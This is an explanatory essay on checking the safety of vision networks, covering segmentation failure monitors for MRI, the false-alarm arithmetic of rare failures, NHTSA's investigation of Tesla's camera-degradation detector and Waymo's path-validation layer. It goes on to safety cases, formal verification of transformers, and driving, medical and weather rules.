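Hospitals often can't inspect a commercial network's internal features, so the most practical monitors need only the scan and the finished outline. *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2026) tested two such monitors on MRI scans of the prostate and the hippocampus, a structure in the brain. The monitors checked outlines produced by nnU-Net, a CNN. On prostate scans, nnU-Net scored 92.8 Dice points at the hospital that supplied its training data and between 18.0 and 89.0 at five others, so the test included many failures.

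One monitor describes the outline's shape with a few numbers, such as its roundness and largest diameter. The other draws the outline on the scan in orange, passes the picture through DINOv3 and collects features from the patches that the outline covers. Each then measures how far the resulting list of numbers $e$ lies from correct outlines in the training data, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$s=(e-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu)$$

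Here $\mu$ is the average of the lists for correct outlines, and $\Sigma$ describes how the numbers in those lists vary together. If each list contains only roundness, and correct outlines average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, an outline with a roundness of 0.60 is four standard deviations from the average and scores 4² = 16.

The table gives the excess AURC multiplied by 100, averaged over the two organs. "Within hospitals" means the researchers ranked each test site's scans separately. "Pooled" means they ranked all the sites' scans together.

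| Monitor | What it needs | Within hospitals | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas-RCA | Alignment with annotated reference scans | 2.05 | 1.75 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Outlines from five networks | about 2.6 | below 1.75 |
| DINOv3, outlined area | Scan and outline | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| Outline shape | Outline only | 2.70 | 2.15 |
| DINOv3, whole image | Scan, with the outline used to select slices | 5.10 | 5.25 |

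A value of 2.05 means the average risk was about 2 Dice points higher than with a perfect ranking. Atlas-RCA uses image alignment to transfer the new outline to each reference scan, then checks how well it fits the expert's outline there, but the alignment can fail without warning. Within hospitals, the study couldn't distinguish either of the new monitors from Atlas-RCA, and some prostate sites supplied only 12 or 13 scans.

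The whole-image version did badly because its features reflect how a hospital's scans look more than whether the outline is right. Medical pretraining didn't help either, as DINOv3 scored slightly better within hospitals than two alternatives trained on medical images when all three were used with the same method. These results show that a vision transformer can be useful for checking a CNN's outlines, however well it draws outlines itself.

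Pooling results across hospitals can make a monitor look better than it is if it only identifies which hospitals have difficult scans. On prostate scans, one method based on whole-image statistics had an excess AURC, where lower is better, of 5.5 pooled and 7.5 within hospitals. A hospital buying a monitor for its own patients should ask for the within-hospital figure, while a company supervising many hospitals needs both.

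Some monitors start with an uncertainty value for every voxel and combine these into one score. A plain average can hide uncertainty about a small lesion, much as the Dice score for a whole liver can hide a missed lesion. *Better than Average* (2026) therefore proposes accounting for where the uncertain pixels are.

Even with a ranking, a hospital has to decide where to stop checking. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) points out that the scores used for ranking don't specify how much to show a reviewer or what share of errors would remain unseen. Conformal risk control uses expert-labelled cases to set a threshold that keeps the expected risk below a chosen limit. Its guarantee depends on new patients resembling those cases, so a hospital that replaces its scanner would need to label new cases.

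### Why most alarms can be false

As with warnings of record-breaking weather, even a good monitor can give mostly false alarms when failures are rare. If a share $p$ of cases fail, and the monitor catches a share $s$ of failures but also raises an alarm on a share $f$ of good cases, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$P(\text{failure}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{s\,p}{s\,p+f\,(1-p)}$$

Suppose perception fails on 1% of camera frames, and a monitor catches 95% of failures with false alarms on 5% of good frames. In 10,000 frames, it catches 95 of the 100 failures and raises 495 false alarms. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, correspond to real failures. To raise that share to half, the developer would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 1% without missing more failures.

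Waiting for several alarms in a row reduces false alarms less than it seems to. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur about once in 8,000 frames, which is still every four or five minutes at 30 frames a second. In practice they cluster, because glare or a dirty lens affects many consecutive frames.

The same monitor could work well in a hospital. If 3% of outlines contain a serious error, as in the earlier example of clinical review, it would flag about 77 outlines in 1,000, and 37% of those would contain a serious error. Clinicians can recheck the flagged outlines before treatment begins, so they don't face the driver's problem of having to respond to hundreds of alarms in a few minutes.

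### Tesla's detector in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving steers and brakes while the driver supervises. In mid-2021, Tesla began removing radar from its system and relying only on cameras. It also introduced degradation detection, software that should detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. NHTSA is investigating whether the software does this.

| Date | Event |
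|---|---|
| 28 November 2023 | A crash with FSD in use kills one person |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts work on an update to the detector, a day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla a detailed information request |
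| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA gives Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions |

NHTSA's investigation began with four crash reports and by March 2026 covered nine crashes, one fatal and another causing an injury. According to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the detector either didn't recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

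Tesla's own analysis concluded that the updated detector might have affected three of the nine crashes, which leaves six even if it had prevented all three. NHTSA is concerned about both the original and the updated detector, and in March it didn't know which cars had the update. It also planned to examine six other recent incidents. There could have been more than nine crashes, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling prevented it from identifying them consistently.

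NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for the figures needed to assess a monitor. They include the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and missed failures, the alarm threshold, and the times between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver receiving an alert. NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

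In its open investigation into the harm from late warnings, NHTSA also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. On the day it sent the request, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports.

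NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for several questions, including those about individual crashes, driver alerts and unnecessary braking, but kept the 12 August deadline for the alarm counts. The investigation was still open at that point. An engineering analysis is a required step before a recall, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), but it isn't a finding that the cars are defective.

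#### Camera-only sensing

The crashes show a weakness of relying on camera images to detect camera failures. If fog hides a vehicle, the driving network and the degradation detector both receive images without it. A radar return from the same spot would reveal a conflict with the camera images. NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of camera-only sensing, but Tesla's conclusion isn't clear from the title alone.

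The nine crashes don't show how much safer the cars would be with radar. Measuring that would require comparing crash rates for similar cars with and without it in the same conditions. NHTSA was still asking for mileage in July. The investigation also leaves out rain and darkness that wipers and headlights can deal with, so it won't explain the large losses at night in the perception tests.

The Tesla case provides no evidence for or against transformers. Glare can remove information from an image before any network processes it, so a CNN would receive the same washed-out pixels. Tesla also hasn't disclosed the layers of its current driving network, and NHTSA has had to ask what algorithms the degradation detector uses.

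### When a driver has to take over

A correct warning doesn't help if it comes too late for the driver to act. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 31 metres every second. If a driver takes three seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake, the car covers 92 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 67 metres, for a total of 159. A driver who reacts in one second needs 97 metres to stop. If the alert comes one second before the car reaches a stationary vehicle, even that driver hits it at full speed.

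Inattention makes the delay longer. IIHS's warning about monotony and excessive trust applies especially to rare failures, because a driver may supervise thousands of uneventful miles before having to react. False alarms also lead drivers to assume that a warning usually means nothing. NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to intervene. It asked Tesla for data on reaction times and asked whether 15 public statements and videos, including one of a driver making espresso with FSD on, imply that the system can do more than it can.

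A better design makes the car slow down as soon as visibility becomes doubtful, before asking the driver to do anything. At 80 km/h, the driver who takes three seconds to react needs 102 metres to stop instead of 159. A false alarm then delays the trip somewhat. Sudden slowing could cause a rear-end crash, so the car should slow down gradually.

### Waymo's check on every path

Waymo's driverless taxis have no driver to warn, so the software has to respond to its own uncertainty. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* describes a separate AI-based layer that checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

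Unlike Tesla's degradation detector, which checks whether the cameras can see, Waymo's validation layer checks whether a planned movement is safe, so it can stop a bad decision made in perfect visibility. But it can't reject a path through a pedestrian unless some part of the system has detected the pedestrian. Lidar and radar make it less likely that the whole system will miss something, but they don't make the layer fully independent, because Waymo says the decoder that proposes paths also produces signals for validating them.

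The layer reduces risk much less if it tends to fail in the same situations as the driving model. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous path once in 100,000 decisions. If the layer misses 1% of these paths, independently of the model's errors, one gets through every 10 million decisions on average. If half of them come from objects that neither the model nor the layer detects, one gets through about every 200,000 decisions, so the layer only halves the risk.

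Waymo's two descriptions don't give the number of paths the layer rejects or the share of dangerous ones it catches. The outside evidence considered so far is indirect. Waymo's low crash rate doesn't show how much the layer contributes. NHTSA's recall reports describe Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses and driving into closed freeway lanes. If the layer was running in those cars, it either accepted these paths or had no rule that covered the situation.

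An outside tester could measure the layer directly by giving it dangerous paths, first with correct information about the surroundings and then with a pedestrian or closed lane deleted from the shared perception data. Comparing how many it rejects in each case would show how much protection remains when perception fails. The tester should also give it safe paths, because a layer that rejects too many of them could leave the car stopped in traffic.

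## Assemble the safety argument and check it against the rules

A developer will have collected dozens of results, such as the number of dangerous paths a safety layer rejects. A safety case organises these results into an argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) calls such an argument "structured, reasoned, and auditable", meaning that an outsider can trace each claim to its evidence. Kshirsagar's *Trustworthy AI for Safety-Critical Perception and Decision Systems* describes how safety cases are spreading from nuclear power and aerospace to medical devices and automated vehicles.

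As of late 2026, none of the main rules for cars, medical devices or weather forecasts sets a separate safety requirement for transformers. Mathematical proofs of a network's behaviour are no substitute for one, because they cover only very small changes to individual images.

### A worked example: a pedestrian detector

A safety case starts with a claim narrow enough to test, then divides it into sub-claims that must all be true. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists the evidence a learned component needs, including data-quality checks, robustness tests and performance figures for varied conditions. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the learned part of a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

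The example below uses invented figures for a car with a detector like BEVFormer. Its main claim is that version 4.1 of the detector misses fewer than one in 1,000 pedestrians who enter the car's path while the car still has room to stop. The claim covers driving in one city at up to 50 km/h, in dry weather or rain, by day or under street lighting.

The limit of one in 1,000 comes from a target for the whole car. Suppose the developer accepts at most one collision from a missed pedestrian per 10 million kilometres, and a pedestrian enters the car's path once every 10,000 kilometres. The car then has 1,000 such encounters for each collision allowed, so it can miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000, assuming every miss causes a collision.

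| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detection at 35 metres is early enough | The car needs 28 metres to stop in rain | Worn tyres or an oily road |
| 2. The training data cover the stated conditions | Counts by light, weather, clothing and type of pedestrian | Few wheelchair users and small children |
| 3. **The miss rate is below one in 1,000 (weakest step)** | 3,000 independent encounters without a miss | Only 150 were in rain at night |
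| 4. Known transformer faults are under control | Half-patch shifts, maps of token norms, checks of position embeddings | Faults nobody has discovered |
| 5. The version on the car's chip behaves like the tested one | Repeated tests with 8-bit numbers and flipped bits | Errors in intermediate results |
| 6. The car notices when its cameras can't see | Tests with dirty, frozen and failed cameras | The monitor and the detector use the same images |
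| 7. The car brakes for every pedestrian it detects | Closed-loop simulation and track tests | Dummies move more predictably than people |

The evidence for sub-claim 3 is weaker when the encounters are separated by condition. By the rule of three, the 3,000 encounters are just enough, but only if the test has the same mix of conditions as the city. The 150 encounters in rain at night show only that the miss rate there is below 2%. If a fifth of real encounters happen in rain at night, misses in that condition alone could amount to 0.4% of all encounters, four times the limit.

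The developer could record about 3,000 encounters in rain at night, or exclude that condition from the claim. If the condition is excluded, the car must detect rain at night and stop driving itself, so the developer would also need evidence that it can do this. NHTSA's Tesla investigation is a reason not to assume that it can.

If an assessor is 95% confident in each of the seven sub-claims, and the doubts are independent, confidence in the whole argument is only $0.95^7$, or about 70%. Only sub-claim 4 is specific to transformers, so a safety case for a CNN would still need the other six.

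### What a formal proof establishes

Tests check individual images, while a proof can cover every image in a defined region. In formal verification, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain, the most studied property is local robustness. For an image $x_0$, a network $f$ and a radius $\varepsilon$, the verifier tries to prove that

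$$\|x-x_0\|\le\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\;f(x)=f(x_0)$$

If $\varepsilon$ limits the change in each colour value to 1/255 of its range, the proof covers every image in which each value differs from the original by at most one brightness step.

The verifier can't try all these images one by one, so it calculates limits for each layer's output. Suppose two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes their sum and another their difference, so both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next neuron adds these results, a simple verifier calculates limits of −4 and 4 for its output. But the output is $(x_1+x_2)+(x_1-x_2)=2x_1$, which can only lie between −2 and 2. If safety requires an output below 3, the simple verifier can't prove that the output meets this requirement, even though it does.

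Better verifiers track how the numbers depend on each other. A complete verifier also splits the region into smaller pieces until it finds a proof or a counterexample, but in the worst case the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the network.

#### Why attention is harder

A convolutional layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies queries by keys, both of which depend on the image. Plotting the product of two varying numbers gives a saddle-shaped surface, which a verifier has to enclose between flat planes to keep the calculation manageable.

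If a query number $q$ and a key number $k$ can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the plane $q-k+1$ is a valid upper bound on their product. At $q=1$ and $k=-1$, the true product is −1, but the plane allows anything up to 3. Another valid plane, $k-q+1$, is exact at that point but equally loose at the opposite corner. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combined the two planes in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* and got tighter bounds for most of their tests on text transformers. One attention head of ViT-Base computes about 2.5 million such products for a single image, so small amounts of slack add up quickly. The softmax and the multiplication by the value vectors add more slack.

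Another kind of proof limits how fast the output can change. If a network's scores change by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the image, and the top score leads the second by $m$, the answer can't change within a radius of

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

$L$ is called the Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows why a large lead alone is weak evidence of robustness. An ordinary CNN's lead of 10.2 points on one image disappeared after a change of about 0.07, while a network built with a known $L$ had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 on the same image. Standard attention has no finite $L$ when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has used this method to certify a transformer at radii comparable to those for CNNs.

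#### The largest networks and radii

| Network | Weights | Images | Change covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two small ViTs | 68,000 to 76,000 | 32 × 32 pixels | 1/255 in every colour value | Proof, where the verifier succeeds |
| BEiT, a ViT, with added noise | 305 million, plus 552 million in a denoiser | ImageNet photographs | Total change of 0.5 or 1.0 | Statistical, for 64.4% or 52.4% of images |
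| LipNeXt, without attention | 1 to 2 billion | ImageNet photographs | Total change of up to 1.0 | Proof, for some of the images |

The small ViTs come from an annual competition for verification software, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). They have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. ViT-Base has more than 1,100 times as many weights. The competition also includes a CNN with 138 million weights, though some of the tests on it change only a single pixel, and larger networks with transformer parts, though the tests on those change only five input numbers.

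The second row uses randomized smoothing, which classifies thousands of noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, there is a statistical guarantee, with a small chance of error, that small changes to the image wouldn't alter the result. This works for large transformers because it needs only the network's outputs. The figures are for the baseline method in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), with 10,000 noisy copies per image. Even for a 32 × 32 image, that took 14 seconds on a fast graphics processor, far too slow for a moving car. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that the technique was designed for classification, while a car needs guarantees about boxes and positions.

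Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers*, add the noise inside a ViT, straight after the patches become tokens. The conversion to tokens is linear, so they can limit its sensitivity. When they added the noise after the first attention block instead, the network learned to ignore it. Accuracy was unaffected, but sensitivity had no limit, so there was no guarantee.

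*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the problem by replacing attention with an operation that shifts some features to neighbouring positions and can't amplify a change. The network's size is therefore no evidence that anyone can verify a large network with attention.

#### Why a proof doesn't cover fog or a new scanner

A total change of 1.0, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by about two-thirds of a brightness step. Fog changes an image far more. The fog described earlier leaves 55% of the contrast at 10 metres. If its brightness is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, it raises the brightness of a pedestrian's dark coat at that distance from 0.2 to 0.47, a change of 69 steps out of 255.

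A new scanner can also change the contrast, noise and spacing of a whole scan. Each proof applies only to the neighbourhood of one known image, and the next patient's scan is a different image. A proof also shows only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If the detector misses a pedestrian in the original image, the proof guarantees that it will miss the same pedestrian in every nearby image.

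Researchers can verify a network against larger image changes by placing an image generator in front of it and varying a few of the generator's settings, such as fog density. A proof would then cover all the fog the generator can produce, but simulated fog can be unrealistic. RoboBEV's fog, for example, ignores distance.

The verification software can be wrong too. In the main part of the 2026 competition, one well-established tool, NeuralSAT, had 94 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winning tool had one. In the worked example, a proof could support sub-claim 5 by showing that tiny rounding errors in the input don't change an answer, but it would add almost nothing to the evidence about rain at night.

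### What the rules require

#### Driving

ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, covers malfunctions such as a failed chip. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, as when a camera and network work as designed but miss a pedestrian in the dark. It requires developers to search for conditions that trigger such failures.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies both standards to AI. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the standard's process as starting with a safety argument and safety requirements for the AI, followed by data management and model development. UL 4600, an American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, concerns the safety case itself. It lists the topics the argument must address but sets no maximum crash rate. All these standards are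 voluntary unless a regulator or a contract makes them binding.

UN regulations bind the countries that apply them, which include the EU's members and Japan but not the United States. Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, and Regulation 171 covers systems that a driver supervises. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving in general and sent it for a vote in June. The draft would require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of cars in use. New UN regulations take effect at least six months after countries receive formal notice, so this one could not take effect before about the start of 2027.

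In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and no federal agency approves a driving system before sale. NHTSA can investigate and order a recall afterwards, and states such as California issue their own permits. The closest federal rule to a perception test is one NHTSA adopted in 2024. It requires new cars to brake automatically for pedestrians in set tests, by day and in the dark. Tests of this kind measure how the car behaves, regardless of which network it uses. The rule was due to apply from September 2029, and the car industry has challenged it in court.

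#### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025 and planned to finalize it in its 2026 financial year. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe the model's architecture, its data and its performance in relevant groups of patients. This is the clearest mention of architecture in any of these rules, but it only covers documentation. The draft has no separate tests for transformers, and FDA guidance isn't legally binding even when final.

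In the EU, most software that outlines tumours for treatment needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices under the Medical Device Regulation. Some older devices can stay on sale under the previous rules until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk class.

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. As of late 2026, these don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states both supported 2 August 2028 in their negotiating positions. Kshirsagar includes autonomous vehicles among the Act's high-risk systems, but the Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle legislation.

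#### Weather

Nobody has to approve a weather model before a forecasting service uses it. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, sets requirements for the forecasting centres it designates, such as exchanging standard verification scores, but it doesn't license individual models. The AI Act doesn't list weather forecasting as a high-risk use.

National weather services set their own conditions for adopting a new model. They usually run it alongside the old one, compare the scores and announce the change in advance. This tests average accuracy well but is much weaker for record-breaking storms, since none may occur during the trial. A service could voluntarily write a safety case, with a claim such as "this ensemble is reliable enough to support flood warnings up to three days ahead in these river basins".

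### Repeat the tests after each update

Retraining a network can improve its average score but make it fail in cases it used to handle. Suppose version 4.1 misses 10 pedestrians in 1,000 difficult test scenes and version 4.2 misses eight. If only two of the eight are among the original ten, the new version has fixed eight failures and introduced six. The developer should run both versions on the same scenes and examine every pedestrian that only the old version detected.

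Stopping distances, the list of hazards and the test scenes remain valid after an update because they don't depend on the network's weights. The developer has to measure miss rates, calibration and the monitor's alarm threshold again, since these can change with the weights. The developer can replay the 3,000 encounters from recordings, but has to repeat the track tests if the new version detects people later than the old one did. A formal proof for the old weights doesn't cover the new ones, although a new certificate takes little computation with the Lipschitz method, which needs only one run of the network per image.

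Reusing a test set makes it more likely that an unsafe network will pass. If each of 20 unsafe versions has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Developers who study the failures and retrain will also gradually fit the network to the test. They should therefore keep some recordings sealed for the final decision and replace them regularly.

Under the FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, a manufacturer can get future changes approved in advance. The plan describes each change, the tests it must pass and its possible effects. For example, a manufacturer could get approval to retrain a segmentation network for a new scanner if its boundary errors stay below a set limit. Replacing a CNN with a transformer would probably fall outside such a plan.

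UN Regulation 156 requires car makers to manage software updates and check whether an update affects the car's approval. In the United States, a car maker can send out a new driving network without federal approval. Weather services have to repeat their checks even when their own model stays the same. AIFS, for example, made larger temperature errors when it was started from a new analysis.

### Are the existing standards enough?

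Supporters of the existing standards can point out that most serious failures in driving, medicine and weather forecasting don't depend on attention, since they also occur in CNNs or graph networks. A rule written for transformers would be hard to apply to hybrids and could be out of date within a few years, as Tesla's change of network suggests. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 already require developers to look for whatever could make their own system fail, including faults at patch boundaries.

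Critics can reply that a general duty to look for faults leaves too much to the developer. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into error limits for the AI component. That work hasn't been done for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. The worked example needed this step to reach its limit of one miss in 1,000, and a developer who assumed fewer encounters could have justified a much looser limit.

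Outside assessors also can't choose the right tests if the developer doesn't disclose the architecture, as with the current Tesla and Waymo networks. A developer could follow every standard above without ever checking for outlier tokens or a mismatched patch grid, and assessors wouldn't know to ask about either problem.

The critics are right about the missing numbers and the lack of disclosure, but neither problem requires a separate standard for transformers. Regulators could require developers to disclose the architecture and version to an independent assessor, justify their error limits for each condition, and test for the design's known faults. These requirements would still apply if the next version used something other than attention.
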